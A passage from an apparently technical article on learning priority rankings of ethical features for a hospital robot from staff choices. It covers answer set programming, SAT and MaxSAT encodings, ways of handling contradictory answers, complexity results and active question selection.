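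ASP prevents this because every fact in an answer set needs a derivation. Jedwabny and colleagues give the formal test for basic programs, which starts with a candidate set X of facts. The test deletes every rule whose body contains "not A" for some A in X, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. X is an answer set only if it is the smallest set of facts that satisfies the resulting rules. Solvers extend the test to choices and sums. In the SAT version, constraints 4 and 5 prevent the same problem by reversing the implication, so that if rank k decides the choice, the sums must be consistent with that.

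### From thirteen rankings to one

Before anyone has expressed an opinion, all 13 rankings of danger (D), lying (L) and unfairness (U) are possible. In the table, ">" means "ranks above" and "=" means "shares a rank with".

| Choice | Rankings it removes | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness rather than danger | U > D > L, U > L > D, L > U > D, U > D = L, L > D = U, D = U > L, L = U > D, D = L = U | 5 |
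| Unfairness and lying rather than danger | L > D > U, D = L > U | 3 |
| Lying rather than unfairness | D > L > U, D > L = U | 1 |

The first choice removes every ranking that doesn't put danger above unfairness. Lying can still be anywhere. The second choice then removes the two rankings in which lying is at least as important as danger. In one of these, D = L > U, the plans tie at the top rank with one wrong each, and the queue-jump then makes the chosen plan worse. The third choice requires unfairness to rank above lying. The program has one answer set left:

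rank(danger, 3), rank(unfairness, 2), rank(lying, 1).

In the earlier examples, the designer ranked lying as worse than unfairness. With a ranking learned from the staff's choices, the robot would instead present a false clearance at one door rather than jump the queue once.

The order in which the choices are processed doesn't affect the final result, but it does affect how many rankings each choice removes. If the program had processed the choice of a lie and a queue-jump over danger first, that choice would have cut the number of rankings from 13 to three, and the choice of a queue-jump over danger would then have removed none. The table therefore doesn't reliably measure how informative each answer was.

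The result also depends on the assumption that every listed feature matters. If the program could leave a feature unranked, so that it never affected a comparison, a second solution would fit all three choices. It would rank danger above unfairness and ignore lying. Nobody in the example had to choose between a plan with a lie and the same plan without one, so the designer alone supplied the assumption that lying counts against a plan.

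### Learning priorities in answer set programming

ASP already has a construct for priorities, called a weak constraint. An ordinary constraint excludes solutions, whereas a weak constraint only adds a penalty at a stated level. At each level, the solver discards any answer set that doesn't have the smallest total penalty. It starts with the highest level, as *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) explains. This is lexicographic comparison, with addition inside each level, so the learned ranking translates line by line:

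```
:~ occurs(danger,T).      [1@3,T]
:~ occurs(unfairness,T).  [1@2,T]
:~ occurs(lying,T).       [1@1,T]
```

The number after "@" is the rank, and T is the step at which the feature occurs. Because T also appears in the brackets, the solver adds a penalty for every occurrence. If T were left out of the brackets, the solver would add the penalty only once, however often the robot lied.

A learner that infers weak constraints from people's choices learns what is very close to a ranking of features. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015) introduced a framework for this, called learning from ordered answer sets. The framework belongs to inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, account for a set of examples. Zhong and colleagues classify the use of inductive logic programming in machine ethics as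 a hybrid approach.

Examples in that field are traditionally positive or negative, marking a solution as correct or incorrect. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains that such examples can't teach weak constraints, because weak constraints don't change what counts as a solution. For the hospital robot, a nurse's statement that a route is acceptable wouldn't help to rank its features, so the learner needs comparisons between routes.

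ILASP, the system the paper describes, therefore also accepts ordering examples. In the paper's illustration, a program offers a user several journeys, observes which ones the user chooses, and learns weak constraints that reproduce those choices. The hospital learner would have the same task, with plans in place of journeys and ethical features in place of their drawbacks. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) describes ordering examples with six comparison operators: <, >, ≤, ≥, = and ≠. The = operator means "equally good", and ≤ and ≥ would let a nurse say that one route is at least as good as another without saying whether it is better.

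ILASP can also handle options whose descriptions leave something open. Suppose the description of the lift route doesn't say whether anyone is waiting. The route then has two versions, one with a queue-jump and one without. A nurse prefers it to a route with a false clearance. ILASP can read her choice in two ways:

- A brave ordering requires that at least one version of the lift route is better than at least one version of the other. The version with nobody waiting has no ethical drawback, so every ranking passes and the learner finds out nothing.
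- A cautious ordering requires that every version of the lift route is better. The queue-jump must then be better than the lie, so lying ranks above unfairness.

The second reading is much stronger, and it is right only if the nurse was thinking about the queue. The reconstruction avoids this problem by requiring a complete description of every plan, but someone still has to make sure that the nurse saw the same description the program used.

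The main difference between ILASP and the reconstruction is that the reconstruction fixes the features and their signs and looks only for ranks, while ILASP searches for the constraints themselves. ILASP could therefore, in principle, find that people object to lying only when a patient is deceived. That would make the hybrid method less dependent on a list of features written in advance, but the search is much larger and slows down badly when there are many features. With fewer things fixed, more explanations also fit the same choices. For example, a system that searches for short sets of rules could reproduce all three of the staff's choices with penalties for only danger and unfairness, leaving out lying. The reconstruction prevents this by requiring every feature to have a rank.

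### What an exact method guarantees

SAT solvers can also learn rules for judging one option at a time. *An Efficient SAT Formulation for Learning Multiple Criteria Non-Compensatory Sorting Rules from Examples* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2018) starts from options that a person has sorted into ordered classes, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The rule has a threshold for each criterion and a list of which sets of criteria are sufficient. With two classes, an option is acceptable if the criteria on which it reaches the threshold form a sufficient set.

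For the robot, the criteria could be speed near people, number of lies and number of people it overtakes in a queue. The encoding has a variable for each value in the data, which is true if the value is good enough, and a variable for each set of criteria, which is true if the set is sufficient. The clauses then require that:

- if one value is good enough, every better value is too;
- if a set of criteria is sufficient, it remains so when it gains a criterion;
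- every option that the person accepted reaches the thresholds on a sufficient set, and no option that the person rejected does.

With ten criteria, there are 1,024 sets and as many variables for them, compared with 100 rank variables in the ranking encoding.

"Non-compensatory" has a narrower meaning here than in lexicographic comparison. A robot that stays far below the speed threshold gets no extra credit to offset a lie. But if honesty and fairness together form a sufficient set, a plan that satisfies both is acceptable even if it is too fast. The rule doesn't have to order the criteria by importance and, unlike a ranking, it can reject every available plan. This method could also infer a speed limit from the routes that staff accept and reject, whereas the ranking method requires a programmer to decide in advance that danger begins at 5 km/h.

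The formulation is exact, so it finds a rule that reproduces all the examples whenever such a rule exists. Belahcène and colleagues contrast this with heuristic methods, which handle larger sets of examples but give no guarantee about the rule they find. The genetic algorithm that Alcaraz and colleagues use to learn weights of reasons is also a heuristic. If a heuristic fails to reproduce two answers out of 40, the answers may be inconsistent with every rule of the chosen kind, or the search may have missed a rule that fits. An exact method distinguishes these cases, because if a complete solver finds no solution, none exists. Belahcène and colleagues also report that their formulation is much faster than earlier exact methods based on mixed integer programming.

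A complete SAT or ASP solver, run to the end, will find a ranking that fits all of a nurse's answers if one exists. If none exists, then she made a mistake (a single wrong click can be enough), the rules gave a plan the wrong features, or she doesn't compare plans lexicographically. A MaxSAT solver can then look for the ranking that fits as many answers as possible. Even a ranking that fits every answer may be wrong about the next pair of plans. More than one ranking may also fit, and a SAT solver normally stops at the first it finds, which may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the variables.

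### Reporting several surviving rankings

Suppose the staff have made only the first two choices, which leaves three possible rankings: D > L > U, D > L = U and D > U > L. The program should report only the priorities common to all the remaining rankings, which here are danger above lying and danger above unfairness. If it reported the first ranking, the robot would jump queues to avoid telling lies, although nobody has compared the two. If it reported the tied ranking, the robot would treat one lie as exactly as bad as one queue-jump, which nobody has said either.

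The program has to look for agreement in comparisons rather than in rank numbers. Danger is at the top of all three rankings, but its number is 3 in two of them and 2 in the tied one, so no statement about its number holds in all three. Two more lines in the ASP program solve this:

```
above(F,G) :- rank(F,R), rank(G,S), R > S.
#show above/2.
```

Clingo, the solver that Jedwabny and colleagues used, can compute the facts that hold in every answer set. For the three rankings, the only comparisons among these facts are above(danger, lying) and above(danger, unfairness).

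With many features, it's often easier to test each priority separately. To test whether danger must rank above lying, the program adds the constraint that it doesn't and runs the solver again. If there is no solution, the opinions imply that danger ranks above lying. Ten features need 90 tests, one for each ordered pair, no matter how many rankings fit the opinions. The program must first check that at least one ranking fits. If none does, no test will have a solution, and the program would report both that danger ranks above lying and that lying ranks above danger.

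A report also needs to distinguish a tie from an open question. If every surviving ranking gives lying and unfairness the same rank, the staff's choices support treating them as equals. If the surviving rankings disagree, the choices don't settle how the two compare. A list that put lying and unfairness on one line wouldn't show which case applies. Weaker agreement is also worth reporting. For example, choosing one lie over two queue-jumps leaves eight of the 13 rankings, and unfairness ranks at least as high as lying in all eight, though not always higher.

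A list of agreed priorities can still leave out some of what the choices imply. Suppose a nurse would rather have the robot speed through the ward than lie and jump a queue. This removes the three rankings with danger alone at the top and leaves ten. No pair of features is in the same order in all ten. In each of them, lying or unfairness, or both, ranks at least as high as danger, but a list of pairs can't express this "or". A robot that relied on the list would therefore have no basis for choosing between the same two plans if it faced them again. The robot can instead keep the constraints themselves and, for each new pair of plans, use the solver to check whether any remaining ranking fails to favor the first plan over the second.

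## What happens when the choices contradict one another?

A set of opinions is consistent if at least one ranking satisfies every opinion in it. The three choices in the last example are consistent, because they leave the ranking danger > unfairness > lying. Suppose one nurse made all three, so disagreement between people isn't the issue, and she then makes a fourth choice in which she would rather the robot endanger someone than jump a queue.

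| Opinion | She accepts | To avoid | What a ranking must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a queue-jump | danger | put danger above unfairness |
| 2 | a lie and a queue-jump | danger | put danger above both |
| 3 | a lie | a queue-jump | put unfairness above lying |
| 4 | danger | a queue-jump | put unfairness above danger |

Opinions 1 and 4 require opposite orders, so none of the 13 rankings satisfies both, and an ordinary SAT solver finds no solution. Belahcène and colleagues accept this outcome for their sorting rules. They assume that the examples contain no noise, and their procedure returns "None" if no rule reproduces all of them. With this approach, the hospital could lose 40 answers because of one wrong click.

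Some contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose the nurse accepts a queue-jump to avoid danger, a lie to avoid a queue-jump, and danger to avoid a lie. Any two of these choices fit some ranking, but no ranking fits all three. Even a single choice can be incompatible with every ranking. This happens if she prefers a plan with two lies to one that differs only in having one lie, because lying counts against a plan wherever it is ranked.

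### Discarding as few answers as possible

One remedy is to let the solver leave some opinions unsatisfied at a penalty, which makes the task a MaxSAT problem. The solver must then satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft ones as it can. The program softens constraint 3 in the encoding above, which requires some rank to decide each comparison in favour of the chosen plan. It keeps constraints 1, 2, 4 and 5 hard, so the solver must still produce a proper ranking. Constraint 6, for "equally good" answers, needs an extra variable per answer that switches the requirement on, and a soft constraint that this variable is true.

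In the ASP version, weak constraints replace the two lines that excluded rankings:

```
:~ opinion(O,better), not explained(O).          [1@1,O]
:~ opinion(O,equal), level(R), not tied(O,R).    [1@1,O]
```

Here the penalties apply to opinions instead of features, and an opinion that fails adds a penalty of 1, however many ranks it fails at. ILASP handles noisy examples in a similar way. Each example has a penalty, and the system minimises the length of the rules it learns plus the penalties of the examples those rules don't explain.

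For the nurse's four opinions, the solution with the lowest penalty, 1, discards opinion 4 and gives the ranking danger > unfairness > lying. Keeping opinion 4 would mean discarding both 1 and 2. If she had given only opinions 1 and 4, ten of the 13 rankings would tie for best by satisfying one of them, and the program could report no priority common to all ten.

The penalties needn't be equal. Suppose the nurse rates her certainty at 3 for opinion 4 and at 2 for each of opinions 1 and 2. Discarding opinion 4 carries a penalty of 3 and discarding the other two carries a total penalty of 4, so the solver still discards opinion 4, even though she was surest of it. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, discuss soft constraints as a way to represent ethical theories. They also describe "fuzzy" constraints, which score a solution by its worst violation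 instead of the total penalty, and consider them useful in safety-critical applications. Applied to the nurse's opinions, that rule would keep opinion 4, because the largest penalty would then be 2 instead of 3.

Discarding as few answers as possible makes sense if mistakes are rare and equally likely on every question. It also treats the discarded answers as worthless, so any reason the nurse had for opinion 4 is ignored.

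### Returning the conflict to the person

Another remedy is to find out which opinions conflict and ask the nurse about them. She shouldn't have to reread all 40 answers, so the program looks for a smallest conflicting set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one opinion is removed. A simple procedure finds one:

1. Start with all the opinions.
2. Take out one opinion and run the solver on the rest.
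3. If the rest are still inconsistent, leave it out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for every other opinion.

The program tries removing each of the four opinions in order, leaving out opinions 1 and 3 but putting back 2 and 4. It can then show the nurse that she accepted a lie and a queue-jump to avoid danger, but accepted danger to avoid a queue-jump alone. If the program had started with opinion 2, it would have found opinions 1 and 4 instead. The set is therefore "smallest" only in the sense that every opinion in it is needed for the conflict. Another conflicting set may have fewer members, and resolving one conflict may leave others. Withdrawing opinion 4 would resolve all the conflicts here, but if the nurse withdraws opinion 2, opinions 1 and 4 still contradict each other.

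For strict rankings, in which no two features share a rank, a program can also explain why a conflict arises. *Preference inference based on hierarchical and simple lexicographic models* (Wilson, George and O'Sullivan, 2017) defines an "inconsistency base" as a set of opinions paired with a set of features. The features must include every one on which the plans in those opinions differ, and each must count against the chosen plan in at least one of the opinions. Opinions 1 and 4 form such a base with danger and unfairness, because whichever feature ranks higher decides one of the opinions in favor of the rejected plan. But an inconsistency base can be larger than necessary. All four opinions and all three features also form one, even though opinion 3 is not part of the conflict.

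Asking the nurse works only if she is available and can tell which answer she didn't mean. She might also change a sincere answer to finish the questionnaire. The program should therefore let her reply that she meant both. That reply would be evidence that the learner's model is wrong.

### Keeping a probability for each ranking

A third approach treats every answer as possibly mistaken and keeps all the rankings, each with a probability. Suppose the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently on each question, and picks at random if a ranking makes the two plans equally good. If R is a ranking that agrees with a of her choices, disagrees with b and ties on c, then

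P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) · (1 − ε)ᵃ · εᵇ · (½)ᶜ,

where P(R) is the probability of R before she answers anything.

As an illustration, if ε = 0.1 and all 13 rankings start out equally likely, the probability that danger ranks above unfairness is 92% after the first three choices and 65% after the fourth. Danger > unfairness > lying is still the most likely ranking, but its probability drops from 54% to 38%. MaxSAT returns that ranking both before and after the contradiction, and only the cost of 1 indicates that the evidence for it has weakened.

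The two methods agree under certain conditions. Among rankings without ties, if all are equally likely at the start, the most probable one is the one MaxSAT would pick with a penalty of ln((1 − ε)/ε) for violating each answer, where ε is that answer's chance of error. The penalty is about 2.2 for a careful answer with a 10% chance of error and about 0.85 for a hurried one with a 30% chance, so one careful answer outweighs two hurried ones but not three. A designer could estimate the error rates by asking some questions twice.

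Loreggia and colleagues suggest something similar for moral uncertainty, pointing to PCP-nets, a kind of preference model that holds a probability distribution over orderings. They describe learning as changing the distribution until one ordering has probability 1. The formula above moves towards that result if the nurse's errors are random. If the same circumstance misleads the program every time, asking more questions will only raise the probability it gives to a wrong ranking.

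### How hard the search becomes

For a strict ranking, a program can test consistency without a solver. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, give a greedy method that builds the ranking from the top:

1. Find a feature that doesn't count against the chosen plan in any remaining choice, and give it the highest free rank.
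2. Set aside the choices in which this feature favours the chosen plan, because it has now decided them.
3. Repeat until every feature has a rank or no feature qualifies.

For the nurse's first three choices, danger ranks first and decides choices 1 and 2. Unfairness counts against the chosen plan only in those two choices, so it ranks next, and lying ranks last. With the fourth choice included, every feature counts against the chosen plan at least once: danger in choice 4, unfairness in choices 1 and 2, and lying in choices 2 and 3. No feature can rank first, so no strict ranking fits all four choices.

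The test's running time grows in proportion to the number of choices times the number of features. For 40 choices and ten features, the product is 400, while ten features have more than 3.6 million strict orders. Counting how often a feature occurs doesn't make the test harder, because when a feature has a rank to itself, all that matters is which plan has more of it. Three extra lies therefore decide a comparison just as one does.

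In *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, Schmitt and Martignon (2006) studied the same problem with yes-or-no features. They proved that their greedy method finds a perfect order whenever one exists, and that "take-the-best", a well-known model of human judgment, may fail to. Take-the-best ranks each feature by its validity, the share of comparisons it gets right among those in which the two options differ on it. Suppose the nurse makes her first three choices and then twice prefers a harmless plan to one with both danger and a lie. Lying gets two of its four comparisons right, and unfairness gets one of its three. Take-the-best therefore ranks lying above unfairness and gets her third choice wrong. The greedy method avoids this because it ignores comparisons that danger has already decided.

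When no order fits every choice, finding the one with the fewest errors is much harder. Schmitt and Martignon proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-complete problem that stays fast as the input grows, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. Unless such algorithms exist, no fast algorithm can guarantee an order whose number of errors is within a fixed multiple of the minimum. The greedy method's guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of features.

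The greedy test also fails when features may share a rank. Suppose someone accepts one lie to avoid two queue-jumps, and one queue-jump to avoid two lies. Each feature counts against the chosen plan in one of the two choices, so neither can be ranked first. But if lying and queue-jumping share a rank, the chosen plan has one fewer violation in both cases, and the choices are consistent. So when the greedy method stops early, it has ruled out only strict rankings, in which no two features share a rank.

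Wilson and colleagues show that testing consistency is NP-complete as soon as two features may share a rank. The test stays easy if the designer fixes in advance which features go together, because each group then works as a single feature. Their proof relies on rankings that leave some features out, which the reconstruction doesn't allow, but it can be adapted by adding one feature and one choice. The added feature strongly favours the chosen plan in every original choice, and the added choice forces that feature below one that the proof needs to include. Anything ranked below the added feature then has no influence on the original choices, just as if the ranking had left it out. The reconstruction's consistency test is therefore NP-complete too.

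The difficulty comes from adding up counts within a rank. Zhu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Importance of Preferences*, let features share ranks but compare plans within a rank without adding up counts, using a rule like the inclusion rule of Grandi and colleagues. Under that rule, if a consistent ranking exists, a fast algorithm finds one with as few ranks as possible. The algorithm puts every feature that opposes no choice in the top rank, then repeats this with the remaining features and the choices still undecided. Satisfying as many choices as possible is still NP-complete under this rule, and Zhu and Truszczynski suggest trying SAT and ASP solvers.

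These results matter less for a hospital that ranks only a few features, because a computer could check every possible ranking. Ten features have about 102 million rankings, including ties. Twenty have about 2.7 × 10²¹, which is too many to check, so the program would have to rely on a solver that might not finish quickly.

### Slips, missing features and changes of context

None of these methods can tell why the nurse contradicted herself. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

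She may have made a slip, such as clicking the wrong plan. If so, she will probably choose differently when the program shows her the same pair again, and discarding her first answer does no harm.

The program may lack a feature that she noticed. In the fourth choice, perhaps the person waiting for the lift was a patient on the way to urgent treatment. The program recorded only a queue-jump, but she was thinking of the delay to the patient's care. Adding that feature and ranking it above danger makes all four choices consistent. Asking her again distinguishes a missing feature from a slip, because she would repeat an answer that was based on the missing feature. But a designer who adds a feature for every awkward answer can explain almost any set of choices, so a new feature should also help to predict her choices between other pairs of plans.

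Her priorities may depend on the context. She might put danger above unfairness on an ordinary ward and reverse the order in the emergency department, where queues reflect medical need. Her answers would then contradict one another only when the two places are combined. Learning a separate ranking for each place fixes this, but leaves fewer choices to learn each ranking from. Separate rankings are necessary only if no missing feature, such as a delay to urgent care, explains the difference. Loreggia and colleagues note that people's ethical judgments can depend on context, sometimes for no clear reason. They discuss CP-nets, which represent conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". However, working out which of two options is better under a CP-net can take a very long time, which may be unacceptable for a machine that has to act quickly.

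### One danger or three lies

The fourth reason is compensation, and here the nurse has made no mistake. Suppose she accepts one lie to avoid one danger, but accepts one danger to avoid three lies. She may think that one false clearance is better than putting someone at risk, but that a robot that lies at every door will destroy the staff's trust in it. Her position is coherent, because both choices follow if one danger is twice as bad as one lie.

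No ranking fits both choices. The gains in the first choice are +1 for danger and −1 for lying. If lying ranked higher, her chosen plan would lose, and if the two shared a rank, the plans would tie, so danger must rank above lying. But the gains in the second choice are −1 for danger and +3 for lying. With danger ranked higher, her chosen plan loses on danger, and the program never reaches the +3 for lying.

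A MaxSAT solver has to discard one of the two answers. If the nurse's other choices also put danger above lying, it discards the second, which was the only evidence of where her tolerance for lying ends. It then outputs "danger above lying" and marks that answer as an error. With this ranking, the robot would tell 30 lies to avoid one dangerous dash, although the nurse has already rejected three.

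Modelling her answers as noisy doesn't help. Suppose danger and lying are the only features, the error rate is again 10%, and she gives the same two answers five times each. The program assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to danger and lying sharing a rank. That ranking agrees with her second answer and makes the first a coin toss, and five tosses landing the same way are more probable than five errors in a row. But it also implies that one lie is exactly as bad as one danger, and she preferred the lie all five times.

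To detect compensation, a program can check whether weights would fit the choices. Zhu and Truszczynski do this for weighted votes with linear programming, a fast method for optimising under linear constraints, and the same calculation works here. Give each feature f a weight w(f) of at least 0, and require that

Σ w(f) · g(f) ≥ δ for every choice.

The program then looks for the largest δ up to 1. If δ is positive, some set of weights reproduces every choice. The nurse's two answers pass this test because danger can weigh more than one lie and less than three. Opinions 1 and 4 in the original example fail it because danger would have to weigh both more and less than unfairness, so compensation can't explain that contradiction.

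If no weights fit the choices, no ranking does either, because widely spaced weights, like the planner's costs earlier, can reproduce any ranking on a finite set of choices. Kohli and Jedidi (2007) explain in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* that a numerical utility can represent lexicographic preferences when the attributes are discrete, as counts of lies and queue-jumps are, but not when two or more can take any real value. Weights can also fit a handful of answers by luck, so asking about one danger against one, two, three and four lies gives better evidence. If the nurse switches her choice once as the lies increase, and switches at about the same point the next day, she is probably weighing amounts.

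A designer who wants to keep the ranking could add a feature for plans with three or more lies and rank it above danger. This change fits both answers, but the robot would then endanger ten people rather than tell three lies.

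## How many choices are needed, and which should be asked?

The number of choices a learner needs depends on how many rankings it has to rule out. To count the rankings, choose which features share the top rank, then count the ways to rank the rest. With danger, lying and unfairness, one feature can be alone at the top in three ways, each of which leaves three rankings of the other two. Two features can share the top in three ways, and all three can tie in one. That makes 3 × 3 + 3 + 1 = 13, as in the earlier example. The same method gives the totals for longer lists:

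| Features | Rankings without ties | Rankings with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 |

These totals apply when the designer has said whether each feature counts for or against a plan. If the program has to learn that too, each feature doubles the total, so five features give 17,312 possibilities and ten give about 105 billion.

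### The fewest questions that could be enough

A choice between two plans has two possible answers, so nine questions can produce at most 2⁹ = 512 different sets of answers. Five features have 541 rankings, so at least two rankings would lead to the same answers. A program therefore needs at least ten questions to be sure of identifying one ranking of five features, and at least 27 for ten features. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes the same difficulty for robots that learn from people's comparisons of the robots' movements, because each comparison carries only a small amount of information.

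With luck, a program needs fewer choices. Nine are enough to determine a ranking of ten features if each compares two neighbours in the ranking. No smaller number can work, because any consistent set of choices fits some ranking with at most one more rank than there are choices. Zhu and Truszczynski prove this bound for their comparison rule, and it also holds when the program adds up counts.

Offering "equally good" as a third answer lowers the guaranteed minimum to six questions for five features and 17 for ten. It also makes ties easier to find. Without that option, someone who ranks lying and unfairness equally can only guess when choosing between one lie and one queue-jump, so the program has to ask about unequal counts, such as one lie against two queue-jumps.

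Practical methods come close to these minimums. If the program can always find two plans that differ in just two features, learning a ranking is the same as sorting a list. The program compares each new feature with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. In the worst case, this takes 8 questions for five features and 25 for ten. Asking about every pair would take 10 and 45 questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) gives the number of pairs as n(n − 1)/2, which reaches 105 for 15 items.

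*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) gives a method for rankings without ties that compares bundles of features rather than single ones. For example, a nurse might choose between a plan with danger and a lie and a plan with unfairness and a breach of privacy. If she prefers the second, either danger or lying ranks highest of the four, and one more question shows which. The program then does the same for the remaining features. Apart from rounding, ranking n features this way takes log₂(n!) questions, which is the theoretical minimum. For ten features, that is about 22 questions. If the program also has to learn whether each feature is good or bad, it needs only one extra question per feature.

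Learning priorities that depend on the situation takes far more questions. Booth and colleagues give the example of a computer buyer who cares more about colour than about the disc drive when choosing a laptop, but less when choosing a desktop. If the order of the less important features can depend on the values of the more important ones, the minimum for ten features rises from about 22 questions to about 747, according to their formula.

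### What the ranking assumption saves, and what it hides

Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, which form 523,776 pairs. A ranking of the features determines which combination is preferred in every pair. If the program assumed nothing about how features combine, it would have to learn an order of all 1,024 combinations. No method could guarantee that in fewer than about 8,770 two-way choices, even without ties.

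If people don't choose by a ranking, the program still gives a verdict on every pair of plans, and some of those verdicts are wrong. For example, a person might give danger a weight of 2.5 and each of nine other wrongs a weight of 1. Her answers to all 45 questions that set one feature against another fit a ranking with danger at the top and the other nine tied below it. That ranking gives the wrong verdict on 31,180 pairs, about 6% of the total. In each, it favors the plan without danger, but she would choose the other plan because it has at least three fewer of the lesser wrongs.

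More questions about single features would never reveal this error. A questionnaire should therefore include some pairs that compare one serious wrong with several minor ones, even when the ranking learned so far implies an answer.

### Learning from random choices

Sometimes the program can't choose its questions, for example when a hospital has already collected its staff's choices. A standard result from learning theory gives a sufficient number of random choices.

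Assume that the program returns any ranking that fits all the opinions, and call a ranking bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than 10% of pairs. A bad ranking fits one random opinion with a probability below 0.9, so it fits m of them with a probability below 0.9ᵐ. With five features there are at most 541 bad rankings, so the chance that any of them fits all m opinions is below 541 × 0.9ᵐ. In general, with N possible rankings, an error rate of ε and a probability of failure of δ, it is enough to have

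m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 10% error and 95% confidence, this gives 93 opinions for five features and 215 for ten. Ten features have almost 190,000 times as many rankings as five, but they need only a little more than twice as many opinions, because m depends on the logarithm of N. The number of opinions is more sensitive to the error rate than to the confidence level. For five features, halving the error rate doubles the number of opinions to 186, while raising the confidence to 99% adds only 16.

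The result assumes that people's choices follow some ranking and that they answer without mistakes. The methods in the previous section do not require error-free answers. The result also assumes that the plans the robot will face come from the same mix as the plans in the questions. This last assumption could easily fail, for example if a hospital asked people about plans for quiet wards and then used the robot in the emergency department.

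The 10% error limit applies to all pairs, including those that every ranking gets right. If one plan involves a lie and another involves the same lie plus a queue-jump, the first is better under every ranking. With five features that count against a plan, 211 of the 496 possible pairs are like this. A ranking could therefore be right on 90% of all pairs and still be wrong on about 17% of the 285 that depend on the ranking. If a designer draws the questionnaire only from those 285 pairs, the same 93 opinions limit the error to 10% of them.

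Linguists have studied the same learning problem. In Optimality Theory, a grammar ranks constraints without ties and chooses between forms of a word by lexicographically comparing how often each form violates each constraint. In *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, Riggle (2009) calculates the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of these rankings, a standard measure of how much data a learner needs. This is the size of the largest set of questions for which every combination of answers fits some ranking. For danger, lying and unfairness, it is two. All four combinations of answers to "danger or lying?" and "lying or unfairness?" fit some ranking, but adding "danger or unfairness?" allows combinations that fit none, because if danger outranks lying and lying outranks unfairness, danger must also outrank unfairness.

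Riggle proves that for k constraints the dimension is k − 1, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. He also cites a guarantee for a learner that predicts each answer and revises its ranking only after a mistake. Such a learner makes at most (k² − k)/2 mistakes, which is 45 for ten features. The limit holds however the questions are chosen, so it would suit a robot that keeps learning while it works, but it requires consistent answers and a ranking without ties.

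### Choosing the next question

A program that can choose its questions should ask about a pair of plans on which the surviving rankings disagree. This is active learning. One simple rule is to work out how many rankings would survive each possible answer and to pick the question with the smallest worst case. At the start, with 13 rankings of danger, lying and unfairness, three possible questions compare as follows:

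| Question | Survivors if she prefers the first | Survivors if she prefers the second | Survivors if "equally good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One danger, or one queue-jump? | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| One lie, or two queue-jumps? | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| One danger, or a lie and a queue-jump? | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The program asks the first question because it leaves at most five rankings. If the nurse prefers the queue-jump, the program repeats the calculation for those five. Asking whether she prefers a lie or a queue-jump would split them into groups of 3, 1 and 1, so the program asks that next. If she prefers the lie, only danger > unfairness > lying remains. The staff in the earlier example needed three choices to reach the same ranking.

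The program can stop before it finds the full ranking, once all the remaining rankings give the same route for each delivery the robot has to make. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* similarly aims to find the best option rather than a complete order. One rule it describes is to update the ranking of the options after every answer, then ask about the unanswered pair nearest the top.

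Removing rankings after each answer is risky if the person makes mistakes. A single wrong click could make the program discard the nurse's real ranking and use the remaining questions to distinguish between wrong ones. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which narrows down numerical utilities in a similar way, explicitly assumes that the person has one true utility function and makes no errors.

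Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when such assumptions fail. They used simulated people, most of whom scored each option by a weighted sum of its features. In each set-up, 50 of them answered 5 to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, and the program predicted their choices on 1,000 new pairs. The study compared random questions with two active methods. One asked about the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the question whose answer was expected to be most informative.

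As long as preferences stayed the same, both active methods predicted better than random questions. Results were mixed when preferences changed partway through. In one test, the simulated person first weighed every feature, then considered only the most important one. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was again predicting better than random questions within ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes they did worse. Active methods use earlier answers to choose each question, so outdated answers lead to badly chosen questions.

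The type of noise mattered too. When people weighed the features consistently but sometimes gave the wrong answer, the Bayesian method was ahead after as few as 20 questions. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, active learning had almost no advantage. Active learning also helped little, and sometimes hurt, when people followed if-then rules but the program modeled their choices as a weighted sum.

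A wrong model is probably a bigger problem for programs that learn rankings, which Keswani and colleagues didn't test. Once such a program has concluded that danger outranks lying, every ranking it still considers possible predicts that the person will choose a plan with three lies over a plan with one danger. Active learning would therefore never ask about that pair, although the answer could show that the person doesn't choose by a ranking at all. Reserving some questions for pairs like this would slow the program a little but make it much easier to correct.

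More recent simulations suggest that people should also be allowed to answer "undecided." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features and used active learning to recover the weights. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 2. At a moderate level of indecision, a program that used the "undecided" answers got the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a program that required a choice every time and 0.34 for one that discarded the "undecided" answers.

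The encoding described earlier also leaves out "can't say" answers, which may be useful evidence. However, a ranking doesn't predict when someone will be undecided, so a learner would need an additional assumption to use those answers. Real people may also say they are undecided to avoid a difficult question, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

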